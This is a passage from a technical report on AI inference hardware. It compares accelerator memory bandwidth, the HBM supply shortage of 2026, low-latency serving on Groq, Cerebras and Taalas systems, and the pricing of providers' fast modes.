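Patel and Singh find a similar gap in AI chips. From NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and HBM bandwidth about fourfold. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at the memory manufacturer Micron, told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the arithmetic speed of accelerators triples every two years. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that his slide showed HBM bandwidth growing by less than a factor of two over the same period. Fireside Alpha (2026), in *Hot Chips '26*, quotes him as saying "more like 2x".

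The table lists the main accelerators from the A100 to those of 2026. The specifications come from NVIDIA and AMD, except those for Google's chips, which come from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026), and those for the B300, which come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Arithmetic speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second, and the last column is memory capacity divided by memory bandwidth.

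| Accelerator | Year | Memory | Bandwidth | 16-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic | Time to read all the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.31 | – | 39 ms |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.99 | – | 24 ms |
| NVIDIA H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.99 | – | 29 ms |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2.25 | 9 | 23 ms |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 268 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2.25 | 13.5 | 34 ms |
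| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 4 | 35 | 15 ms |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 5 | 40 | 19 ms |
| Google TPU 8t | 2026 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – | 12.6 | 33 ms |
| Google TPU 8i | 2026 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | – | 10.1 | 33 ms |

Rubin is on sale. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and expects customers to install it in volume in the second half of the year. Google's systems should also start running later in 2026, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

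The table gives each chip's ordinary, "dense" speed. Makers often advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when a set share of the weights is zero. NVIDIA labels its 16-bit figure for the B200 as dense, but the figure is probably the sparse speed, because it would make the B200 fourteen times as fast as the A100. The table halves it, which makes the B200 seven times as fast.

From the A100 to Rubin, over about six years, memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 9.4, or 45% a year. Arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 53% a year and memory capacity by 24%. Bandwidth slightly more than doubled every two years, compared with a factor of 1.6 in the older record. Much of the improvement comes from larger packages, since the A100 has one processor die and Rubin has two. Bandwidth per die grew by a factor of about 1.7 every two years, close to the old rate.

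The memory wall, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, is narrowing for 16-bit numbers but widening for 4-bit numbers. Since 2022, the number of 16-bit operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte has fallen from 295 on the H100 to 281 on the B200 and 208 on Rubin. The number of 4-bit operations has risen from 1,125 on the B200 to about 1,820 on Rubin. The extra arithmetic speeds up prefill but does little for decode, so bandwidth is the better guide to how fast users receive output.

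Number formats with fewer bits have sped up decoding by reducing the bytes that must be read. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs two A100s, and a user with a short context can receive at most 29 tokens a second. At half a byte (4 bits) per weight, the limit on a single Rubin GPU is nearly 550. The smaller format accounts for a factor of four in that increase. Designers can't repeat this step many more times, because a 4-bit weight has few bits left to remove.

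The bandwidth figures for the 2026 chips changed several times before launch. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA first advertised 13 TB/s for Rubin, then raised its target to 22 TB/s to catch up with AMD, and had to ask memory makers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard. AMD's figure rose from 19.6 TB/s, reported in CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs*, to 23.3 TB/s.

Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, and each data pin carries about 9.4 gigabits a second. AMD's MI455X has twelve stacks, so it reaches a higher total bandwidth with only 7.6 gigabits a second per pin, but AMD has to buy 50% more stacks for each chip.

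Links between chips have improved at a similar pace to memory. Link bandwidth per GPU rose from 0.6 TB/s on the A100 to 3 TB/s on Rubin, or about 1.7 times every two years. For a single user, the delay on these links matters more than their bandwidth, but makers seldom publish it. Gupta and Mugazambi state that a dedicated circuit in the TPU 8i cuts the on-chip delay of combining partial results fivefold, and that a new arrangement of links shortens the longest route between two chips in a group of 1,024 from 16 steps to 7. They give no delay in microseconds, so it is hard to tell how close the chip comes to the 1.5 microseconds that LIMINAL assumes.

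### Speed when the memory is full

The time to read a chip's whole memory has fallen much less than bandwidth has risen, because capacity has grown too. It fell from 39 milliseconds on the A100 to 15 on Rubin, so the limit for each user when the memory is full has risen from about 25 to 67 tokens a second in six years. Adding chips does not raise this limit if the operator fills their memory as well.

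An operator who wants faster output can read only part of the memory in each pass. At 500 tokens a second, a pass can last at most 2 milliseconds, in which a Rubin GPU reads 38 GB, or 13% of its capacity. An A100 would read 4 GB, or 5%. The rest of the memory could hold experts that the current token doesn't use, or the caches of waiting users. It can't give an ordinary transformer a longer context at that speed, because bandwidth limits the context long before capacity does.

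Some newer chips take longer to read all of their memory than older ones. The B300 has about 50% more memory than the B200 but the same bandwidth. Google stayed with HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, for both of its new chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than its predecessor but 11.5% less bandwidth, apparently because slower memory is cheaper and easier to produce.

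Google designed the TPU 8i for inference and tripled its on-chip SRAM to 384 MB so that more of the KV cache can stay next to the arithmetic units. Each chip can hold about 1,500 tokens of Llama 3 405B's uncompressed cache. A group of chips can split a longer cache, but the weights still have to come from HBM.

### Why memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

Memory used to improve mainly because manufacturers made the cells smaller, so each chip held more bits for about the same cost. Shrinking the cells has become much harder for both SRAM and DRAM.

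An SRAM cell normally has six transistors, four of which form a loop that holds the bit. The two halves of the loop have to match closely, but random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors shrink. If the halves differ too much, the cell can lose its bit during a read or fail to change during a write. Designers of other circuits saved space by building transistors from fewer of the thin silicon fins that carry current. The smallest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so they could not save space this way.

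TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI processors, shrank its smallest SRAM cell from 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process to 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process. The cell stayed at 0.021 in the main version of the 3-nanometre process, although other circuits became considerably denser. The 2-nanometre process shrinks the cell by less than a fifth. At 0.021 square micrometres each, the cells for one gigabyte take up 168 square millimetres, not counting wires and control circuits, which is about a fifth of the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print.

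The difficulty in DRAM is the capacitor, which leaks charge. The chip restores the charge only once every few tens of milliseconds, so the capacitor must hold enough to remain detectable until then. As cells became narrower, manufacturers kept up the charge by building taller capacitors, which are now dozens of times as tall as they are wide. Capacitors this thin are difficult to etch and can lean against their neighbours, and their insulating layer cannot get much thinner without leaking. Manufacturers are working on new cell layouts, but none of the accelerators in the table uses them.

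GPUs have gained HBM capacity mostly by using more DRAM chips. The A100 has five stacks of eight chips, or 40 chips of 2 GB each. Rubin has eight stacks of twelve, or 96 chips of 3 GB each. The number of chips grew by a factor of 2.4 and the capacity of each chip by a factor of 1.5, which together increased total capacity 3.6-fold.

Taller stacks are harder to cool. The bottom layers produce the most heat but the cooling is at the top, so the heat has to pass through the entire stack, according to Sreeramaneni in TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). Taller stacks are also less reliable, because one faulty DRAM chip can put the whole package at risk. Micron says HBM failures caused about 17% of the unplanned interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3.

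### Why HBM needs three times the silicon

In a package with two GPU dies and eight HBM4 stacks, memory makes up about 90% of the silicon, or roughly eight times the area of the GPUs. Micron says that the same capacity takes about three times as much wafer area in HBM as in DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in servers and personal computers. (Chips are cut from round wafers of silicon, and a factory can process only so many of these a month.)

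Most of the extra area makes the chip faster. Manufacturers divide a DRAM chip into banks, which are blocks of cells that can work independently. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks and a DDR5 chip has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. Running so many banks at once requires more area for data paths and power. Each chip also needs room for the vertical connections that carry data through the stack. An HBM3E chip can supply 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 chip. According to ServeTheHome, packaging and manufacturing complexity also contribute to the threefold figure.

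The figure compares HBM3E with DDR5, so it probably understates the penalty for HBM4. When asked whether newer generations were narrowing the gap, Sreeramaneni said it was "definitely not getting better", because pin speeds, bank counts and chip sizes all keep rising. Micron sells HBM and may have an interest in presenting it as difficult to make, but two months earlier the company had similarly told investors that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit and that the ratio is increasing (S&P Global, 2026).

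HBM can therefore take up a larger share of factory capacity than its share of memory output. If HBM made up a tenth of the bits that memory makers produce, it would use a quarter of their wafers. Until new factories open, each additional gigabyte of HBM reduces the output of ordinary DRAM by about three gigabytes.

Memory makers have accepted this trade because HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5. A wafer of HBM therefore brings in about two-thirds more revenue than a wafer of DDR5, though some of that pays for stacking and packaging. HBM has to sell for more than three times as much per bit to match ordinary DRAM's revenue per wafer. When ordinary DRAM becomes more expensive, either HBM buyers have to pay more too or manufacturers have a reason to switch wafers back.

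### The shortage of 2026

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, produce more than 90% of the world's DRAM. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites projections that data centres will take about 70% of all memory output in 2026. Micron had promised all of its 2026 HBM to customers before the year began, and it expects supply to stay tight well beyond 2026.

Prices of ordinary DRAM have risen steeply as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, by 58 to 63% in the second and by 13 to 18% in the third. Together these increases bring prices to about three and a half times their level at the end of 2025. The rise slowed in the third quarter because makers of consumer electronics had reached the limit of what they could pass on to customers, not because supply had improved. A 32 GB memory kit for a personal computer sold for about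 $392 in August, up from between $110 and $140 a year earlier.

Scarcity explains much more of these prices than production costs do. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron expected revenue of about $50 billion and a gross margin of about 86% in its next quarter. At that margin, making the chips costs the company about 14 cents per dollar of sales.

The shortage may already be affecting how much memory AI systems have. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise*, memory would have made up about 29% of the cost of parts in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA cut the ordinary DRAM attached to the rack's CPUs from about 54 TB to 28 TB but left the 20.7 TB of HBM unchanged. This is a second-hand report, and NVIDIA's own page still lists up to 54 TB. If the report is right, operators will have less of the memory they use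 to store KV caches while users are away, and will have to move more of those caches to flash or recompute them.

The same report estimates the cost of the original 54 TB at about $1.2 million, or $22 a gigabyte. At that price, the ordinary DRAM needed to store one user's 64K-token cache for Llama 3 405B costs about $370. Grouped-query attention and compressed caches save operators more money when memory is this expensive.

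More factories would relieve the shortage, but each costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start operating. CSIS cites industry forecasts that shortages could last through at least 2027, and its *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* says SK Hynix's planned plants are unlikely to help before late 2027. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* forecasts that Micron's new plants will open in 2027 or 2028. Until then, manufacturers can increase output mainly by improving their processes and by moving more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

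### Whether existing chips can meet demand

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce. It covers all 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025. These are versions of the B200 and B300 that NVIDIA installs in racks of 72, and together they provide about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes they all serve Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. In the estimate, each weight takes half a byte, each value in the cache takes one byte, and every user receives at least 35 tokens a second.

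The calculation assumes a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Prefill on a GB200 rack takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Decode reads the 500 GB of weights once for each of the 1,000 tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, plus half a millisecond per user for the caches. Because a server can run prefill for one batch while decode for another waits for memory, the time per batch is the longer of the total arithmetic time (1.5 milliseconds per user) and the total reading time (869 milliseconds plus 0.5 per user). The two are equal at about 870 users, and beyond that a larger batch doesn't increase total output.

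Epoch AI then adds speculative decoding, which multiplies the total by 1.6 to 2, and adjusts the result to match 111 test runs of a closely related model. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their listed arithmetic speed and 30% of their listed bandwidth, and each pass takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The 30% also covers the time GPUs spend exchanging data, so memory alone probably reaches a higher share of its listed bandwidth. The adjustment lowers a rack's output from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

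All the chips together could then produce 20 billion output tokens a second. The total falls to 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are 16 times as long as those in the first case.

Demand is harder to measure. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, but most of these were probably input. Epoch AI puts the output at around 130 million a second, which today's chips could supply several times over even with the longest prompts. It also estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Today's chips could supply the upper figure with short prompts but not with very long ones.

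Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the available measures of demand grow about tenfold. At those rates, demand of 4 billion tokens a second would overtake a supply of 20 billion in about 18 months, and a supply of 6 billion in less than five months. If demand starts at 200 million and prompts stay short, it would take more than four years to overtake supply. These results vary too widely to show much about when a general shortage would begin, but they suggest that long-context work would run short first.

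Some of the assumptions in Epoch AI's supply estimate probably overstate how much computation long prompts need. An agent sends nearly the same text to the model at every step, and providers keep the KV cache so that they don't have to process that text again. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the input is already cached when it converts Apple's reported spending into tokens, but its supply estimate assumes that every request is new and its whole prompt has to be processed. With 80% of the input cached, prefill would take far less arithmetic, and the chips could serve more long-context users than the estimate allows if there were somewhere to store the caches.

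Other assumptions are generous. Companies need some of these chips for training and experiments, so not all 3.4 million can serve users. Epoch AI also projects that total memory bandwidth will grow 4.1-fold a year, but bandwidth per accelerator has grown by only about 45% a year since 2020, so the number of accelerators would have to nearly triple every year. Newer accelerators each need more HBM, and Epoch AI extends the past trend without calculating whether memory makers can supply enough.

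If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. It considers this tolerable because small models have been matching large models released only a short time earlier.

### Oversupply after earlier booms

Memory shortages have often ended in a glut. High prices lead several manufacturers to build factories at the same time, but the factories open two or more years later, when demand may have weakened. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, the industry held 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory in early 2023, during the last glut, and stocks did not return to normal until 2024.

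Some of today's demand may also be temporary. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes reports of hoarding by traders and large manufacturers, who could stop buying and start selling once prices fall. Because of the industry's history, memory makers remain wary of building too much capacity, which makes a glut less likely but prolongs the shortage. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) also names future overcapacity as a risk.

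The argument that this boom is different rests on how companies buy HBM. Ordinary DRAM is a commodity, so manufacturers undercut one another when there is too much of it. They sell most HBM to specific customers for specific accelerators, often under agreements made a year ahead. These agreements protect manufacturers only until they expire, which takes less time than building a factory. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* concludes that the memory market remains cyclical but is becoming less so.

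Because HBM uses three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM, a downturn in AI spending would be worse for memory makers. If HBM takes a quarter of DRAM wafers and manufacturers moved them all back to ordinary DRAM, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by a third without any new factories. Gross margins are above 80%, so prices could also fall a long way before manufacturers had to cut production.

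A glut would make memory cheaper, so AI companies that still had money to spend could attach more DRAM to each rack and keep more caches ready for use. Lower prices would not raise the bandwidth of chips already in service, so users would not receive tokens any faster unless providers used the savings to run smaller batches.

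## Measured speeds of services built for low latency

Some machines get around the bandwidth limit by keeping a model's weights in SRAM on the processor chips or by building the weights into the circuits. They can generate text for a single user 10 to 100 times as fast as an ordinary GPU service. But they hold very little data for their price, so a large model needs many chips and leaves little room for KV caches.

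According to *Cerebras*, an analysis by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, about $1 million buys one wafer-sized Cerebras processor, about 50 of the Groq chips that NVIDIA now sells, or 16 NVIDIA GPUs. The wafer holds 44 GB of memory, and the Groq chips hold 25 GB in total. Sixteen GPUs with 288 GB each hold about 4,600 GB.

The table shows how many chips each of three designs would need to hold a trillion weights at one byte each, with no space for caches. The count for Taalas, which builds the weights into the chip, assumes 8 billion weights per chip, as on its first product.

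| Design | SRAM per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Chips for a trillion weights | Where the KV cache is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 2,000 | SRAM on the LPUs, or HBM on separate GPUs |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 23 | SRAM on the wafers, with ordinary DRAM as overflow |
| Taalas HC1 | – | – | 125 | on the chip |

### Groq's chip in NVIDIA's racks

In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed the technology behind Groq's chips, which are called language processing units (LPUs). It now sells the Groq 3 LPU in racks of 256 called Groq 3 LPX. One rack can read its SRAM at about 40,000 TB/s, roughly the combined HBM bandwidth of 2,000 Rubin GPUs.

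With only 0.5 GB on each chip, dozens or hundreds of LPUs have to share a model, and the time spent exchanging partial results could easily cancel out the gain. According to NVIDIA, the design shortens these exchanges by scheduling them in advance. A compiler works out, to the clock cycle, when each piece of data will cross each link, so chips don't have to request a link, wait until the receiver is ready or compete with other traffic, as they do on most systems. They also work in units of 320 bytes, so a chip can send the first part of a result while it is still computing the rest. Some of the synchronization delay therefore overlaps with useful work, whereas LIMINAL's formula adds all of it to every token.

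Operators can combine an LPX rack with a rack of Rubin GPUs in several ways. If the model and the cache fit in SRAM, the GPUs can process the prompt and send the cache to the LPUs, which do all the decoding. For larger models, the GPUs can keep the cache in HBM and compute attention, while the LPUs run the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the weights. The two racks must then exchange results for every token at each layer that attends to the full context. For speculative decoding, the LPUs can run a small model that drafts several tokens for a large model on the GPUs to check.

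Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed and quality of AI services, tested an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, Google's 31-billion-weight model. NVIDIA reports that the median speed was 3,431 tokens a second with 100K tokens of context and 3,382 with 10K. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* lists the same model at 35 tokens a second.

At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. The rack could read all of its SRAM in 3.3 microseconds, which explains why a context ten times as long made no visible difference to speed. Nearly all of the time probably goes to sequential steps, such as passing results between chips and from layer to layer, so more SRAM bandwidth would hardly make this system faster.

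In its own test on coding questions, NVIDIA measured a median of 4,767 tokens a second. The higher speed may come from speculative decoding, because code is often easier to predict than prose. NVIDIA does not say whether either test used speculative decoding.

Gemma 4 31B is small enough to fit in one rack together with its cache. For a model with 2 trillion weights and a context of 400K tokens, NVIDIA projects roughly 400 tokens a second or more per user, using LPX and Rubin racks together. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that LPX was in full production and that Nebius would be the first cloud company to adopt it.

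Groq's own cloud service is slower, even with smaller models. Artificial Analysis' *Groq* lists 891 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, and 645 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Cerebras's wafer

Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, the WSE-3, consists of 84 connected dies, and SRAM takes up half of its area. Data can move between any two parts of the processor without leaving the silicon.

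The WSE-3's weak point is its external bandwidth. It can send and receive only 150 GB a second, about a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU can exchange with neighbouring GPUs. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how the wafer is made. The equipment prints one pattern 84 times, and the copies have to be identical for the dies to connect. Circuits for external links would therefore take up space on every die, although only the dies at the edge could use them.

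These links are too slow for each layer to be split across several wafers. Cerebras (2026) reports assigning each wafer a group of consecutive layers instead. The weights stay in place, and the much smaller intermediate results pass from wafer to wafer until the last one produces the token.

Llama 3 70B takes four wafers in this arrangement. Only one wafer works on a given user's token at any moment, so keeping all four busy requires tokens from at least four users in progress at once. A larger model on sixteen wafers requires tokens from at least sixteen users. Each user also has a KV cache, which takes up space in the same SRAM as the weights.

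At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fits on 19 wafers with 26 GB to spare, but a single user's cache at 128K tokens would take 34 GB even at one byte per value. Cerebras attaches a server with 6 TB of ordinary DRAM to each system to move caches off the wafer, but Xie and colleagues calculate that each transfer takes several milliseconds. They expect newer models with compressed caches to ease the problem considerably. The extra DRAM exposes Cerebras to the memory shortage even though the company uses no HBM. Rising memory prices led Xie and colleagues to raise their estimate of one system's parts cost from $350,000 to $450,000.

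In late 2024, Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit weights, citing measurements by Artificial Analysis. Each token took 1.03 milliseconds. Reading all 810 GB of weights at the wafer's full bandwidth would take 0.04 milliseconds, and the arithmetic would take about 0.05. More than 90% of the time must have been spent on other things, such as moving results across and between wafers. As with the LPU, memory bandwidth was no longer the main limit.

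gentic.news reports 981 tokens a second for Cerebras on a model with a trillion weights. An independent third party validated the result, but Cerebras has not named it or published the full method, so this figure is weaker evidence than the one for Llama.

The models on offer give some idea of what low-latency serving costs. In May 2026, the largest model in regular service on Cerebras's public cloud was GPT-OSS-120B. The company had withdrawn Llama 70B and 405B, possibly because they were too expensive to serve. By August it was offering larger models, including Kimi K2.6, to companies with dedicated systems.

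Cerebras also limited contexts on its public service to 128K tokens. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that nearly half exceeded that limit. In their example, a customer would need 24 Cerebras systems to serve DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights. The same money would buy five racks of GB300 GPUs with roughly 95 times as much fast memory. That memory would let the racks serve far more users at once, but each user would receive tokens more slowly.

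### What OpenAI runs on Cerebras

OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) confirms that Cerebras hardware runs the Ultrafast version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which a small group of customers began using in August. Ultrafast generates up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the Standard service. Cerebras says the weights, their precision and the context settings are the same as on the Standard service, so the extra speed does not come from a smaller or more compressed model. Both speed figures come from the companies that provide the service.

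A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, is faster still. Xie and colleagues say it was designed for the wafer and shares the architecture of GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux put its speed at over 1,200 tokens a second (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does, because agents also spend time running tools and waiting for other software. Cerebras tested Ultrafast on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal and engineering documents, and found that it finished tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If tokens arrived 14 times as fast and nothing else changed, tool use and waiting would need to take up only about 12% of the original time to limit the overall speedup to 5.6 times.

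Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports a larger gain in speed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Ultrafast answered them in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Because the test compares different models in different coding tools, the sevenfold difference also depends on how much each model writes before it answers.

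OpenAI may not stay with Cerebras for its next fast service. Formosa Deportiva's *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week* reports a claim by SemiAnalysis that the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.1 Sol will run on NVIDIA GPUs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Cerebras was "a close partner", but the quoted part of his reply does not address the claim. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI considers GPUs fast enough for its premium service.

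Other companies plan to combine the two kinds of hardware. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a cloud service that will run some phases of inference on GPUs and others on Cerebras wafers, with a goal of up to 3,000 tokens a second.

### Taalas and weights fixed in the circuit

Taalas, a start-up founded in Canada in 2023, built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its HC1 chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator and gives the company's own figure of 17,000 tokens a second per user. According to The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, Cerebras reaches about 2,000 with the same model and Groq about 600.

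The chip can run only the model it was made for. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) notes that users can still set the context window's length and fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. An operator has to buy new chips to switch to a new model. CNX Software reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power, which could make frequent replacement affordable.

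The KV cache can't be part of the fixed circuit, because it changes with every token. A long context therefore needs as much rewritable memory on this design as on any other.

At 8 billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need about 125 chips. Each would hold a different part of the model and so need its own circuit pattern. Signals would also have to cross between chips for every token, which the HC1 avoids because its whole model is on one chip.

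### Kog's test on ordinary GPUs

In May 2026 the company Kog released a preview that generates 3,000 tokens a second for a single request on a server with eight standard data-centre GPUs. NicoConstant's *Real-time LLM Inference on Standard GPUs* illustrates the appeal for agents with a task that requires 50,000 tokens, which takes about eight minutes at 100 tokens a second but under 20 seconds at 3,000.

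Kog's model has only 2 billion weights, which take up 4 GB at two bytes each. NicoConstant estimates that eight H200 GPUs can together read 30.7 TB/s in practice. That limits the model to about 7,700 tokens a second for a short context, so Kog's software would have reached about 40% of that limit on those GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model with one-byte weights would have a limit of about 440 tokens a second on the same server, and 40% of that is roughly 170.

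The result is still useful evidence about software, since most inference programs fall well short of what GPUs can do for a single user. Kog combined model design with low-level GPU code to narrow this gap. It argues that the same approach would work for large mixture-of-experts models, but the preview demonstrates it only on the small model.

Larger models on conventional cloud services have also become faster. vLLM, an open-source inference project, reports that DigitalOcean used its software to serve DeepSeek V3.2 at up to 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times what most providers report for that model.

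### Comparing the measurements

The table lists the main results in order of model size. "Up to" marks a provider's stated maximum.

| Hardware or service | Model | Context | Precision | Tokens a second per user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | Kog, 2B | – | 16-bit | 3,000 | Kog |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 17,000 | Taalas |
| Groq cloud | Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 645 | Artificial Analysis |
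| Groq cloud | GPT-OSS-20B | – | – | 891 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 100K | no reduction | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, on NVIDIA's system |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | – | – | 4,767 | NVIDIA |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, about 120B | – | – | over 1,200 | OpenAI |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 405B | – | 16-bit | 969 | Cerebras, citing Artificial Analysis |
| DigitalOcean | DeepSeek V3.2, 671B | – | – | up to 230 | DigitalOcean |
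| Cerebras | unnamed, 1,000B | – | – | 981 | unnamed third party |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol, size undisclosed | – | same as standard | up to 750 | OpenAI |

Each result is evidence that a machine has reached the stated speed, but a customer with a larger model or a longer document could get a much lower one. All the speeds of 3,000 or more are for models with 31 billion weights or fewer. Only the LPX test gives a speed at a long context, and Gemma 4 31B is small enough that its weights fill only part of the rack's SRAM.

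Speed also depends on the number of other users. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* states that the company tests services every six hours and sends several requests at once to imitate normal use. Its regular figures for Groq's cloud are therefore a better guide to everyday service than those from Kog's preview, which handles one request at a time. The LPX test is harder to interpret because the system was in NVIDIA's own data centre and NVIDIA does not say how many requests it was handling.

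Definitions of speed also differ. Kog counts only the decode phase. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* describes a measure that divides output tokens by the full duration of a request, which would include the wait for the first token. A service with slow prefill would look worse on that measure than on Kog's.

The best-documented speed for a large model is 969 tokens a second, for Llama 3.1 405B. This is just below the 1,000 to 2,500 tokens a second that Davies and colleagues calculated for leading models on current and upcoming technology.

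### Fast modes and their prices

Most customers who pay for faster service in 2026 get much less speed than these special machines can deliver. OpenAI and Anthropic sell a fast mode for some of their models, which runs the same model faster at a higher price.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for $10 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers a median speed of more than 80 tokens a second, measured over five-minute periods. The fast versions of two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, cost twice the standard prices that OpenAI introduced in July.

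OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists the fast mode of the company's flagship model at double the standard rate, with prices of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. Vercel, which routes customers' requests to AI providers, measured a median of about 84 tokens a second for Astra's fast mode in live traffic. Earlier terms were less generous, with fast mode for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool running 1.5 times as fast at 2.5 times the cost, according to Brave New Coin.

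Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was supposed to be 2.5 times as fast. Xie and colleagues checked the speed with data from OpenRouter, another service that passes on requests. Standard Opus 4.6 ran at about 40 tokens a second, while the fast mode fell from over 100 to about 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed. Anthropic's later fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.8, seems to be quicker. Er states that Ultrafast is five times as fast as this mode, which implies that the mode runs at about 150 tokens a second.

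Cost alone does not easily explain a sixfold price premium. In Epoch AI's simplified model, the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest, though that calculation leaves out long contexts. Xie and colleagues believe the fast mode of Opus 4.6 had the highest profit margin of any Anthropic product. SemiAnalysis itself spent 80% of its AI budget on this mode in April 2026. When Opus 4.7 came out without a fast mode, many SemiAnalysis engineers kept using Opus 4.6.

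NVIDIA expects customers to pay even more for speed combined with a long context. In a projection for Rubin and LPX racks, it assumes a price of $6 per million tokens for a 2-trillion-parameter model with 128K tokens in its cache. For faster service from a model of the same size with 400K tokens, it assumes $45 or $150, depending on the speed. The $150 price is 1.5 times what OpenAI charges for output from GPT-6 Astra in fast mode.

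## Tests of whether more context and faster generation improve results

Customers who pay for a fast mode get answers sooner, but not necessarily better ones. To test whether more context or reasoning improves a model's work, researchers vary the length of the text, the software that manages it, or the number of tokens the model may write, and compare the scores. They rarely change the hardware, so most of the evidence on the value of memory and speed is indirect.

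### How far context windows have grown

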